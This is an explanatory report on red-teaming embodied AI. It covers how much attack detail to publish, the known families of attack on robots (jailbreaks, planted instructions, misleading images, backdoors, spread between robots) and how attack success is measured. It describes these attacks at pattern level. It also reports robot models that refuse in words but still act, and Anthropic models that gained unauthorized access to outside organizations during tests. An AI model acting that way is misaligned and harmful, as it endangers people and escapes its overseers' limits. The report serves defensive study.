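# Testing embodied AI for vulnerabilities and reporting the results without operational attack detail

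## What is a pattern-level finding, and what is operational detail?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid or a vehicle. Researchers attack these systems to learn how they fail, which is called red-teaming, and then publish the results. Manufacturers can use a published attack to fix a robot, but someone else can use it to make a robot hurt a person, so researchers have to choose how much of each attack to publish.

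Some reports on embodied AI vulnerabilities include only a pattern-level finding: the kind of attack, its cause, the conditions under which it works and how often it worked. They withhold the operational detail, meaning the exact inputs, tuned settings, credentials or code that a reader could use to carry out the attack.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a cup in the sink. Two designs are common for turning that request into movement.

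A robot with an LLM planner uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, to turn the request into a plan or into code, which separate robot software then executes. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defenses, divide the process into four parts:

1. The planning module takes the request, together with data from the cameras and other sensors, and breaks it into steps: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink, let go.
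2. The translation module converts each step into commands that the robot's software accepts.
3. The execution module, which is the motors and grippers, carries out the commands.
4. A feedback loop returns the new state of the room to the LLM, which can revise the plan if the cup has slipped.

A single vision-language-action (VLA) model takes the camera images and the instruction and outputs the arm's movements. An LLM planner, by contrast, produces a plan that a guardrail (a check outside the model that blocks or changes unsafe plans or movements) can inspect before anything moves. A VLA model may not produce a written plan, in which case the guardrail can inspect only the movements.

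Whether a movement does harm depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues note that a command to move forward may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a human operator. A chatbot's filter can reject some text wherever it appears, but a robot's filter needs information about where the robot is and who is beside it. People also have less time to step in. A chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas in industrial control loops the delay between generating an action and physically executing it is typically under a second, according to Failure-First, a small research project on how embodied AI fails.

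Robot makers cannot avoid the problem by removing the dangerous ability. Failure-First's *Five Paradoxes of Embodied AI Safety* argues that a robot that follows instructions well is useful in safe settings and dangerous in unsafe ones, and that the instruction can be the same in both.

### Terms for describing an attack

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safety training should make it refuse. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the forbidden text appears. On a robot, the model must also produce a series of commands that the robot's software accepts and its body can perform, a requirement Huang and colleagues call policy executability. Many jailbreaks written for chatbots fail this requirement because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that the robot does not have.

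An *attack family* is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness, even if their inputs differ. Two jailbreaks with no words in common belong to the same family if both work by presenting a forbidden request as part of a fictional scene.

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker knows, can reach and wants. Huang and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights and the robot's full set of commands.
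- A gray-box attacker might know which LLM the robot uses and how the robot's software calls it, but has no access to the motor controllers or hardware safety filters.
- A black-box attacker can only speak or type to the robot.

White-box tests find the worst case, but Huang and colleagues rate them the least practical because they represent an attack by a malicious insider or one that follows a complete leak. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if its designer knew the defense it would face.

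The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that meet a study's definition of success. According to Failure-First's account of the Blindfold study, 18 of 20 attack sequences on a robot arm produced the intended physical outcome, a rate of 90%. A study that counted every harmful plan, whether or not the arm completed it, could report a different rate for the same 20 attempts. The threat model matters just as much, because a white-box attack with a high success rate may be of no use to a person who can only talk to the machine.

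### Six levels of detail

A description of an attack can stop at any of six levels of detail. In an invented example that shows the differences, a robot sorts socks into drawers by color, and a prankster changes the light bulb so that white socks end up in the yellow drawer.

| Level of detail | What it would contain in the sock case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The class exists | Colored light can make sock-sorting robots choose the wrong drawer. | Pattern-level |
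| Why and when it works | The model reads color straight from the camera image and makes no correction for the lamp. The trick works at night with a single lamp on and fails in daylight. | Pattern-level |
| Aggregate measurements | Under the lamp, 62 of 100 white socks went into the yellow drawer. In daylight, 3 of 100 did. | Pattern-level |
| Scenario descriptions | One winter evening a guest offers to replace the bulb above the laundry basket. The owner then asks the robot to put away the school socks. | Disputed |
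| Exact inputs and settings | The make of the bulb, its color setting, its distance from the basket, the owner's exact words and the robot's software version. | Operational |
| Code that generates attacks | A program that tries bulb settings on any sorting robot until most of the socks land in the wrong drawer. | Operational |

The manufacturer learns most from the explanation of why and when the trick works. An engineer can use it to add a color correction without knowing which bulb the prankster bought. The measurements help the engineer judge how urgent the repair is.

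Exact inputs and attack-generating code are both operational detail, but the code stays useful longer. A bulb setting may stop working after the next software update, while an attacker can rerun a program that searches for settings to look for another. A *proof of concept*, a working demonstration that somebody can exploit a vulnerability, usually contains exact inputs, code or both.

Scenario descriptions are harder to classify. The scenario in the table has no tuned settings in it, and a safety team could use it as a test case. But it also describes an everyday situation that an attacker might not have thought of, in which a harmless-looking act has a bad result. Much depends on how much detail the author includes. "A guest changes the bulb" reveals little, but adding the bulb's color, its position and the owner's words turns the scenario into a set of exact inputs.

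Publishing only the pattern also limits readers who have no wish to attack anything. People outside the laboratory can't rerun the sock test from the figure of 62 in 100, so they have to take the figure on trust. Failure-First recommends publishing the structural finding without reproducible attacks, and acknowledges that this reduces scientific reproducibility.

### How one project states the distinction

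Failure-First describes all its adversarial content on its home page as "pattern-level description for testing, not operational instructions for exploitation". Its policy, set out in *Our Commitment*, is to publish what fails and why, and to withhold working exploits, specific attack prompts and step-by-step instructions. The policy also includes coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a vulnerable system first and publishing after an agreed time for repair.

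Failure-First applies this policy by keeping its pattern-level findings in a public repository (an online store for code and data). A private repository holds operational scenarios, traces (records of individual test runs), and the outputs of the software that graded them.

Failure-First describes what it withholds in two ways. *Our Commitment* keeps attack prompts private regardless of how much harm they could add. Elsewhere, Failure-First says it withholds operational details that would materially increase capability for harm. This second rule is looser because it would allow Failure-First to publish a prompt that adds nothing to what attackers already have.

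Scenario descriptions can be either pattern-level findings or operational detail. Wedd (2025), in *Failure-First Embodied AI Adversarial Scenario Dataset*, calls all the scenarios in the dataset pattern-level descriptions, while the project's account of its repositories lists "operational scenarios" as private material. Both statements can be true if the project keeps one set of general scenarios and another of detailed ones. But then readers can't tell from the word "scenario" which kind is meant, and this is the main reason to treat scenario descriptions as disputed.

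*Our Commitment* calls the project's methodology, datasets and tools open source, so that other researchers can verify the findings. But Wedd's *Failure-First*, a draft benchmark paper, keeps the benchmark, the grading transcripts and the software for reproducing the results in the private repository. Researchers at accredited institutions, government safety bodies and security teams at leading AI companies can get access under a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else can read the method and conclusions but cannot check the scores against the underlying material.

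None of this is an industry norm. Failure-First publishes its own work, and its founder, Adrian Wedd, is the only human on the team. The other named staff are sessions of Claude Code, an AI coding tool, each running with a standing brief. The project also sells red-team assessments that draw on its research. Its counts are inconsistent. The report that sets out the repository split gives 24 families of attack on VLA models but tabulates only 13, and another Failure-First page gives 42. Growth over time may explain the 42, but not the mismatch within one report. Failure-First is therefore a good source for how a researcher might word the distinction, but weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

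### Older catalogues of weaknesses and attack patterns

Computer security specialists have sorted this kind of knowledge by level of abstraction for much longer. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, runs the public catalogues Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists weaknesses, and Common Attack Pattern Enumerations and Classifications (CAPEC), which lists ways of exploiting them.

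MITRE's *CAPEC Glossary* distinguishes three terms that reports on robot attacks often confuse. A *weakness* is a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. An *exploit* is an input or action designed to take advantage of a weakness and cause a harmful technical effect. An *attack pattern* is the common approach and attributes involved in exploiting a weakness. In the sock case, the missing color correction is the weakness, the specific bulb and setting are the exploit, and misleading the camera with colored light is the attack pattern.

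CWE arranges weaknesses from the general to the specific. The most abstract level is the pillar, and MITRE's *CWE Glossary* gives "incorrect calculation" as an example. The next levels are classes, such as uncontrolled resource consumption, then base weaknesses, such as failing to keep a file path inside the directory where it belongs, and finally variants. The base level is the most relevant to pattern-level reporting because MITRE defines a base weakness as abstract but with "sufficient details to infer specific methods for detection and prevention". That is a fair minimum standard for a pattern-level finding about a robot. To meet it, a report that colored light can confuse the robot would have to describe the missing color correction.

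CWE has begun to address AI. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, and its entries can link advice to stages of AI development. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists the entries that are unique to machine-learning products or common in them.

CAPEC also describes attack patterns at three levels of detail. A meta attack pattern describes a technique abstractly, often without reference to a specific technology, and MITRE recommends it for design-stage threat modeling. A standard attack pattern has enough detail for a reader to understand the specific technique. A detailed attack pattern usually targets a specific technology and sets out the complete course of the attack.

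A published "pattern" can include operational detail. According to MITRE's *New to CAPEC?*, most CAPEC attack patterns contain an "execution flow", which gives an adversary step-by-step instructions for finding targets, testing whether they have the weakness and carrying out the exploit. Failure-First would call that operational and keep it private. The guide's worked example is "Using Unpublished Interfaces", an attack through functions that a program's designers did not mean to make public. MITRE calls this pattern well known, so publishing its steps reveals little. Publishing the steps of a new attack on a robot may reveal more, so a promise to "publish only patterns" is hard to assess until the researcher specifies the level of detail.

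MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces CAPEC's patterns to in-depth analysis of specific real-world exploits. A pattern-level finding with a measured success rate likewise depends on somebody having built and run the attack. Publishing only the pattern tends to hide this origin, but the operational detail still exists and somebody has to store it.

### When the pattern is already the attack

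All six levels rest on the assumption that a reader can know the pattern and still lack the means to carry out an attack. This hardly holds for the family that Failure-First calls *semantically benign attacks*, because anyone who understands the definition can make up an example. These attacks are ordinary instructions with nothing suspicious in their wording that are dangerous because of the robot's surroundings. The simplest case is the instruction to step forward beside a person.

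Failure-First concludes that this family of attacks has no component to redact, so removing the dangerous part would mean not publishing the finding at all. It contrasts this with biology, where review before publication assumes that an editor can remove a specific mutation or synthesis route and leave the scientific contribution intact. Other attacks on robots do allow that kind of redaction. Failure-First gives the example of a long plan that drifts toward harm over many steps, where knowledge of the general risk is separable from the particular sequences that exploit a given model's planning.

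The claim that nothing remains to redact goes a little too far, even by Failure-First's own account. For semantically benign attacks, the same report recommends that researchers publish the pattern but withhold the specific scenarios, because those add little for defenders. Exact wording may matter as well. Huang and colleagues report research in which two requests with the same meaning led a robot to behave differently. An attacker could therefore learn more from a tested list of phrasings that reliably produce the dangerous movement than from the general pattern alone. The list would be most useful to someone who wants the same result from many robots at once, and much less useful to a person standing next to a single machine, who can rephrase the request and try again.

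## Which families of attack on embodied AI are known?

An attacker can make a robot do harm by giving it an ordinary instruction in a dangerous place, changing what it reads or sees, tampering with its training, feeding it false messages from another robot or breaking into its software. Two surveys cover these attacks. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) groups attacks by the assumption that each one breaks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) codes 58 attack studies collected by August 15, 2026.

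### Six families

| Family | How it works, in general terms | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The attacker words a request so that the model accepts a task it should refuse. | Safety training makes the model refuse harmful tasks. |
| Instructions hidden in the environment | The attacker places text where the robot will read it and treat it as an order. | Only the user can give the robot orders. |
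| Misleading images or objects | The attacker alters what the sensors pick up, so that the robot misjudges the scene. | The sensor data match the scene. |
| Backdoors planted in training | The attacker tampers with the model before delivery, so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. | A model that does well in tests is safe to use. |
| Compromise spreading between robots | One compromised robot sends messages that lead others to act wrongly. | The other robots in the team are honest. |
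| Conventional flaws in the device, its radio links or its cloud service | The attacker uses an ordinary software or hardware weakness to control the robot. | Only the owner can send commands. |

Robots allow a kind of jailbreak that chatbots do not. Huang and colleagues describe cases in which a model refuses a request in words but still produces the commands to carry it out. A filter that checks only the model's spoken reply would miss this.

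Hidden instructions and misleading images can both reach a robot through its camera, but they need different repairs. If a robot reads a sign correctly and obeys it, the fault is that it treated the sign as an order, not that its camera failed. Liu and colleagues point out that filtering for malicious wording does not solve this, because the wording may be innocent.

In attacks that use misleading images, the error starts in the sensor data and can grow. The robot misjudges an image and moves, which changes the camera's view, and the next image may mislead it further. Ma and colleagues describe FreezeVLA, an attack that instead uses altered images to make a robot stop acting altogether. They also include attacks on the shape of objects, in which a slight deformation can make a gripper fail.

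Backdoors are difficult to find by testing because their designers try to preserve the model's normal performance. Some backdoors also survive further training by the robot's buyer. An attacker can produce a similar effect without changing the training, by planting bad examples in the material the model consults while it works. If the robot has long-term memory, one brief intrusion could affect many later tasks. Only 2 of the 58 attacks Liu and colleagues coded involve memory or other stored context.

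Most research on how a compromise spreads between robots uses simulation. Some evidence comes from hardware, but it involves conventional security flaws as well as language-based attacks. The researchers who found a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models say it could spread from robot to robot without human help, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, gives a second-hand account of a demonstration in Shanghai in which a hijack reached nearby robots.

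Huang and colleagues cover only three of the six families in their survey: jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that the model reads). They limit the survey to attacks on reasoning and planning, and leave out attacks on low-level perception and motor control.

### Classification by entry point

Liu and colleagues classify an attack by its *attack surface*, the first point at which the attacker can directly corrupt something the robot relies on, and treat the technique separately. For example, a backdoor planted in training counts as a supply-chain attack, even if a picture triggers it months later. To classify an attack, a researcher answers up to twelve yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes.

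The table gives the number of studies that involve each entry point, out of 58 on attacks and 61 on defenses.

| Entry point | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, models and supplied components | 16 | 12 |
| The user's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Memory, conversation history and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| Signs, screens and other readable things nearby | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
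| The robot's record of its own position and the objects around it | 4 | 8 |
| The model's internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Goals and plans | 17 | 22 |
| Commands, code and action outputs | 29 | 46 |
| Robot software, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Motor control and stopping | 5 | 18 |

One study can appear in several rows, which inflates the counts for the later stages. For example, RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks on robots, enters through the user's instructions, but Liu and colleagues also list it under plans and commands because its effects reach them. The 29 attacks on commands and action outputs therefore include many that started at another stage.

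Three quarters of the defenses work on commands and action outputs, where a check can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. But Liu and colleagues warn that such a check may not recognize a poisoned memory or a false claim from another robot.

The counts show what researchers have studied, and Liu and colleagues say that the counts do not measure risk. Researchers often study attacks on images partly because measurable tests for them are fairly easy to build. The count for robot software and networks is low partly because the survey is about robots that run on large AI models. Only 5 of its 58 attack records are included mainly to cover the surrounding infrastructure.

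### Classification by broken trust assumption

Ma and colleagues sort attacks on the model under three assumptions:

- *Intent integrity* means that the robot's goals and decisions reflect what a well-meaning user wants. Jailbreaks and backdoors break this assumption.
- *Cross-modal consistency* means that the robot correctly connects what it sees with the user's words and with its own actions. Misleading images break it.
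- *Agent-environment stability* means that the robot can rely on its physical surroundings. Altered objects and planted text break it.

They discuss conventional attacks on sensors, controllers and timing separately.

The boundaries between families are hard to apply. The attacks CHAI and SHAWSHANK both use text in the robot's surroundings. Ma and colleagues put CHAI under cross-modal consistency and SHAWSHANK under agent-environment stability, while Liu and colleagues give both the same codes. A reader looking for all the known attacks that use signs would have to search two of Ma and colleagues' groups.

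A longer table in the same survey is more practical because it lists narrower assumptions, such as the belief that a model whose words are safe will also act safely. A defender can test that assumption by giving the robot requests it should refuse and comparing its reply with the commands it sends.

### Classification by consequence

Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) classify harms rather than attack methods in *RoboJailBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks on robots. They started from two safety standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, the second of which covers robots that share a workspace with people. A language model summarized the standards into candidate categories. Human experts then removed overly specific categories, merged overlapping ones and added others from accident reports and earlier research. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were another source.

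The result is 18 categories, which fall into three rough groups:

- **Contact and movement:** collision with people, collision with robots, collision with objects, excessive force or pressure, unsafe motion, and entrapment or crushing.
- **Privacy:** unauthorized capture, misuse, sharing and retention of data.
- **Social and criminal harm:** discrimination, deception or manipulation, public disruption, pornography, hateful conduct, terrorism or weaponization, theft, and trespassing.

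The list has no obvious place for a robot that stops when somebody needs it. A robot blocking a busy street would count as public disruption, but a hospital robot that freezes on its way to a patient fits none of the list's categories. Liu and colleagues include an entry point for attacks on stopping and availability, and consider them potentially as serious as a dangerous movement.

The categories also show the kind of harm but not its severity, so touching someone's sleeve and breaking their arm could both count as collisions with people. Ma and colleagues describe another project, ANNIE, that grades safety violations as critical, dangerous or risky, using limits on speed, separation and collision.

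### One prank, classified three ways

Suppose a household robot is carrying laundry down a hallway to the bedroom. A prankster has taped up a cardboard arrow pointing into the living room. The robot follows the arrow and knocks over a tower of cushions.

| Classification | Label for the prank | What a defender learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Readable things nearby | The robot should not let a sign override its owner's instruction. | How much harm the attack can do |
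| Broken trust assumption | Agent-environment stability or cross-modal consistency | The design relies on the surroundings being honest, so other planted cues may work too. | Which part of the robot to repair |
| Consequence | Collision with objects | The robot should slow down and stop before it touches something. | How the attacker got in |

Suppose the prankster changes the hallway bulb instead of using the arrow, so that the robot fails to see the cushions. The consequence is the same, and a bumper that stops the robot on contact would limit the damage in both cases. But the entry point is now the camera, so a rule about ignoring signs would not help.

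For a manufacturer, the entry point is the most useful of the three labels because it narrows down what to repair. A pattern-level report should include it along with the consequence, which helps the manufacturer decide how urgent the repair is.

### How many attacks reached a real robot?

Liu and colleagues' coding table also records where researchers tested each attack. Counting its entries gives these totals:

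| Test setting | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 24 |
| Real robot | 16 |
| Other physical tests, including some on mobile robots | 9 |
| Described only as physically realizable or transferable | 3 |
| Other, mostly experiments on robot software and networks | 6 |
| **Total** | **58** |

About 41% of the attacks ran only in simulation. Sixteen, or about 28%, ran on something labeled a real robot in the table, and 13 of those also ran in simulation.

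The share of attacks that reached a real robot varies by entry point. It was 7 of 16 for attacks through training data, models and supplied components, and 4 of 15 for attacks through the user's instructions. Three of the four attacks through messages between robots ran only in simulation.

These figures are approximate. "Physical tests" could cover anything from a printed picture in front of a camera to a moving machine. The table lists AttackVLA, a benchmark of attacks on VLA models, as simulation only. Ma and colleagues say it included real-world tests, so the true number of simulation-only attacks may be a little below 24.

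An attack that works in a simulator may fail on a physical robot, because simulators tend to simplify vision, physics, communication delays and emergency stops. For example, a misleading image may stop working when the light changes or the robot approaches from another angle. Success in a simulator is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work in a real setting.

### Ten weaknesses in one robot dog

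Most of the studies in these surveys concern the AI model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a different team from the one behind the survey of LLM-controlled robots, examined a whole machine. They chose the Unitree Go2, a relatively cheap four-legged robot popular with universities and hobbyists, and tested its radio links, phone app, cloud service, AI module and hardware ports. They found ten weaknesses in three layers:

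| Layer | Number | General kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control modules | 5 | Weak encryption and authentication during wireless setup, exposed network credentials, a missing identity check and a weak login |
| Core components | 4 | Inconsistent safety behavior in the AI module, a phone app that forwards commands without checking the sender, and two flaws in how the cloud service handles ownership |
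| External expansion interfaces | 1 | A hardware port that gives unprotected access to the robot's software |

Only one of the ten is in the AI model, whose safety behavior changed with the language of the conversation. Huang, Li and colleagues observed insults and unsafe dialogue. They argue that the same weakness could lead to unsafe movement where conversation and control are closely linked, but they do not report any such movement.

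Several of the other nine do not require an attacker to fool the model. Forged movement commands can reach the robot without passing through its conversational AI, and someone who can replace the robot's software can also disable its safety checks. Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that always refuses harmful requests, could not make up for weak authentication or an unprotected port. Their findings support this conclusion for the Go2. Only 2 of the 61 defenses in Liu and colleagues' survey cover robot software, networks and cloud services.

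The ten weaknesses differ in how easy they are to reach. Some require an attacker within Bluetooth range, others require access to the same network or to the owner's phone, and the hardware port requires physical contact with the robot. Without a threat model for each weakness, the count of ten is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a particular owner.

The paper also describes the fifth weakness in two ways, as an unsafe Wi-Fi configuration in the summary and as a weak login in the detailed account. An engineer who had only the summary could look for the wrong fault.

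Huang, Li and colleagues argue that the Go2's problems reflect structural weaknesses across legged and humanoid robots. This is plausible because other robots also depend on phone apps, radio links and cloud accounts, but the team tested only one robot model from one manufacturer. A second assessment supports their view of Unitree but does not extend it to other makers. In a conference talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported flaws in Unitree's radio links and cloud services. They also used prompt injection against a robot's AI agent to gain full control of the robot's software. Testing the AI model and the device separately could miss attacks that use the model to reach the rest of the machine.

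## How is a robot tested under attack, and what does the score mean?

A controlled test starts with a threat model and a list of tasks the robot should refuse. Researchers make the forbidden requests plainly, then attack the robot in simulation and repeat some of the attacks on a real machine. They then judge the results and report a success rate for each attack family. Even when two studies follow all of these steps, their rates may not be comparable, usually because the studies count different things as success.

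### What counts as success

Suppose a tester tries to make a household robot throw a cushion at its owner. The model may comply in its text reply but produce a plan that calls a throwing function the robot does not have. It may produce a plan the robot can execute, but the gripper may drop the cushion. Or the cushion may hit the owner. An attack success rate could count compliant replies, executable plans or harmful physical results.

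Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, introduced Blindfold, a jailbreak for robots with LLM planners that presents a harmful task as a series of ordinary-looking actions. They report two rates. What they call the attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the system's safeguards. The task success rate is the share of *those* attempts that go on to produce the intended outcome. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that the robot carried out. In simulation, the results for two planners were:

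| LLM planner | Got past the safeguards | Carried out, of those that got past | Carried out, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |

Phi-4, the smaller model, looks more vulnerable than GPT-4o if an attack counts as successful when it gets past the safeguards. If the robot has to complete the task for the attack to count, GPT-4o looks much more vulnerable because it is better at planning.

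### The threat model and the prohibited tasks

Huang, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker in a public place, such as a factory or a mall, who can speak or type to the robot and look around beforehand. The attacker has no access to the model and gets one attempt at each task.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLA models against an attacker who makes an ordinary task unsafe by adding an object to the scene, without ever speaking to the robot. The attacker can adjust the scene up to ten times after seeing how the robot moves. This attack requires far more access than one spoken request.

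Researchers should finalize the list of prohibited tasks before they run the attack, so that they cannot drop tasks on which the attack fails. Each task must also be possible in the scene, because a robot that cannot find a cushion has not refused to throw it. Huang, Yang and colleagues removed tasks that their simulator did not support, which left 187.

In RoboJailBench, Yeke and colleagues pair a harmful request with a harmless one for each of 590 scenes. The pairs expose a model that gets a good safety score by refusing everything. Ninety scenes are new, five for each of 18 categories of harm. The other 500 come from existing image collections of robot work and driving, and they cover the categories unevenly because the objects in each image limit which requests make sense.

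### The plain-request baseline

Some models accept harmful requests without any attack, so testers need to make each request plainly first and count only the increase under attack as the attack's effect. In the Blindfold simulations, the robot with GPT-4o carried out about 7% of the requests when they were made plainly and 72% under attack.

Yeke and colleagues gave five models plain requests, and the models rejected between 88% and 98% of the harmful ones. They then tested four jailbreak attacks and two defenses on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots. One defense is a fixed prompt reminding the model that the scene is real. The other, RoboGuard, checks the robot's plan against safety rules. The table pools their results over the 590 scenes.

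| How the tester made the harmful request | Accepted, no defense | Accepted, safety prompt | Accepted, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reworded to hide the harm | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Through an automated search for jailbreaks (RoboPAIR) | 56% | 53% | 36% |
| As part of a role-play | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| In a way meant to make the model refuse in words but act anyway | 9% | 2% | 9% |

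The last attack did worse than a plain request, possibly because RoboJailBench cannot detect its success. Yeke and colleagues show the model a single still image and have it answer "okay" or "deny", so a model that denied the request and then moved anyway would count as safe. More generally, the benchmark measures whether a model agrees in words. The team did not run a robot or check whether the model could produce a working plan.

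The baseline also varies by scene. The model accepted 35% of the plain harmful requests on one collection of robot-arm images and 1% on the driving images. Rewording the requests raised both figures to almost 100%, so nearly identical attack scores reflect an increase of 64 percentage points on the robot-arm images and 97 on the driving images.

The comparison between the defenses favors RoboGuard because the team counted an attack against it only if the undefended model had also accepted the same request. This meant that RoboGuard, unlike the safety prompt, could never score worse than no defense. On the driving images, the automated search succeeded more often with the safety prompt (82%) than without it (70%). However, RoboGuard was also at a disadvantage, because converting a request into a plan sometimes dropped the word that made the request dangerous.

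Both defenses preserved most of the robot's usefulness. With the safety prompt, the model accepted at least 90% of the harmless requests in every collection, and with RoboGuard it accepted all of them. Yeke and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in a harmonic mean, an average that is zero if either part is zero, so a robot that refuses everything scores zero. On this measure, each defense scored higher than the other on three of the six collections.

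### Simulation

A simulator lets researchers repeat a dangerous event hundreds of times without breaking anything. It also records contacts, forces and positions, so researchers can define a violation in advance and detect it automatically.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to test six VLA models in 135 scenarios. Average success rates ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, an open-source model, to 95.5% for π0.5. A related model, π0, caused a violation in 0.5% of runs in unaltered scenes and in 93.2% of runs under attack.

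Those rates apply to an attacker who can keep adjusting the scene. Before any adjustment, the added objects led to violations in 39% to 57% of single runs, depending on the model. The team also took scenes already tuned against π0.5 and replayed them on that model. A single run then ended in a violation 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five runs did so 87.7% of the time. The 59.3% figure is the better guide to what will happen if the robot meets such a scene once.

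In about half of all runs, averaged over the six models, the robot completed its task but also violated a safety rule. A test that checked only for task completion would have passed all of these runs. In fewer than 3% of runs, the robot violated a rule without ever touching an object it needed for its task, so the violations came mostly from robots that were attempting the task.

Zhang and colleagues also used their data to train a guardrail that stops a robot when the model's internal signals resemble those of earlier unsafe runs. It cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks used in training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. It also lowered the robot's success at normal tasks, by 4 and 10 percentage points respectively.

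### The physical trial

Results from a simulator need a check on hardware, and the check needs precautions of its own:

- Testers replace people and dangerous materials with harmless substitutes. Huang, Yang and colleagues used a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid, but left the descriptions given to the model unchanged. As far as the planner knew, the person and the poison were real.
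- Limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles reduce the force of a mistake. The Blindfold team turned on these limits in the robot arm's built-in safe mode.
- Somebody within reach of an emergency stop watches every run. The button has to work even if the model or the robot's software has failed.
- An isolated network keeps the robot and any software agents away from other machines. If the planner runs in the cloud, the network should allow that one connection and block the rest.

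The last precaution matters for software as well as robots. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests in an environment inadvertently connected to the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026, as reported in Tolomia, *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

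Huang, Yang and colleagues ran a physical trial in which they connected GPT-4o to a six-joint robot arm and attacked it with 20 prohibited tasks. Eighteen tasks got past the safeguards, and the arm carried out 12. Failure-First gives 90% as the rate for physical outcomes, but that is the rate for getting past the safeguards. The arm carried out 60% of the 20 tasks.

Even the 60% score does not measure how often a robot would injure someone. Five of the 20 tasks were privacy violations, and a slow gripper touching a toy is weak evidence about what a faster one would do to a person. The team also gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that poor vision would not spoil the test, but a robot attacked outside the test might not have them.

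Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test of RedVLA on real robot arms controlled by π0 and π0.5. They report success rates above 80%, with ten trials for each of three tasks. This confirms that the problem can occur outside the simulator, but there were too few trials to measure precisely how often it occurs.

### How much can 20 trials show?

Chance affects a small trial. If the Blindfold team repeated its experiment with 20 similar tasks, it might get 16 past the safeguards, or all 20. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are compatible with the result. The simplest formula for 18 out of 20 gives about 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

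$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Outcome in the Blindfold trial | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the safeguards | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Carried out by the arm | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39% to 78% |

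The second interval includes 50%, so the trial does not show that the arm would carry out most tasks of this kind. Both intervals are valid only if the tasks are a fair sample. The researchers chose the 20 tasks as representative and used one arm and one model. The formula can't account for those choices.

### Who judges the result?

Yeke and colleagues made judging easy by restricting the model to two answers, and Zhang and colleagues could read violations from the simulator. Other tests produce free text, plans or video, and a grader has to decide whether each output is harmful. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. Failure-First reports 47,303 results graded this way.

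A grader can mark a harmless run as harmful, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful runs that it catches. The observed rate mixes correct detections with false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true rate})\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

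$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a study reports an attack success rate of 40%. Failure-First measured a false-positive rate of 30.8% for one small grading model. If the study used that grader, and if the grader caught 90% of the harmful runs, the true rate would be:

$$\frac{0.40-0.308}{0.90-0.308}\approx 0.16$$

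In 1,000 runs, about 155 would be harmful, and the grader would catch 140 of them. It would also flag about 260 of the 845 harmless runs, so most of the 400 runs counted as successful attacks would be harmless.

The corrected figure of 16% is uncertain because the false-positive rate comes from only 39 cases. If all 39 were harmless runs, the Wilson interval for that rate is about 19% to 46%. A false-positive rate of 19% would put the true success rate at about 30%. If the rate were 46%, the grader would flag more than 40% of runs even if every attack had failed, so the study would provide no evidence that the attack works.

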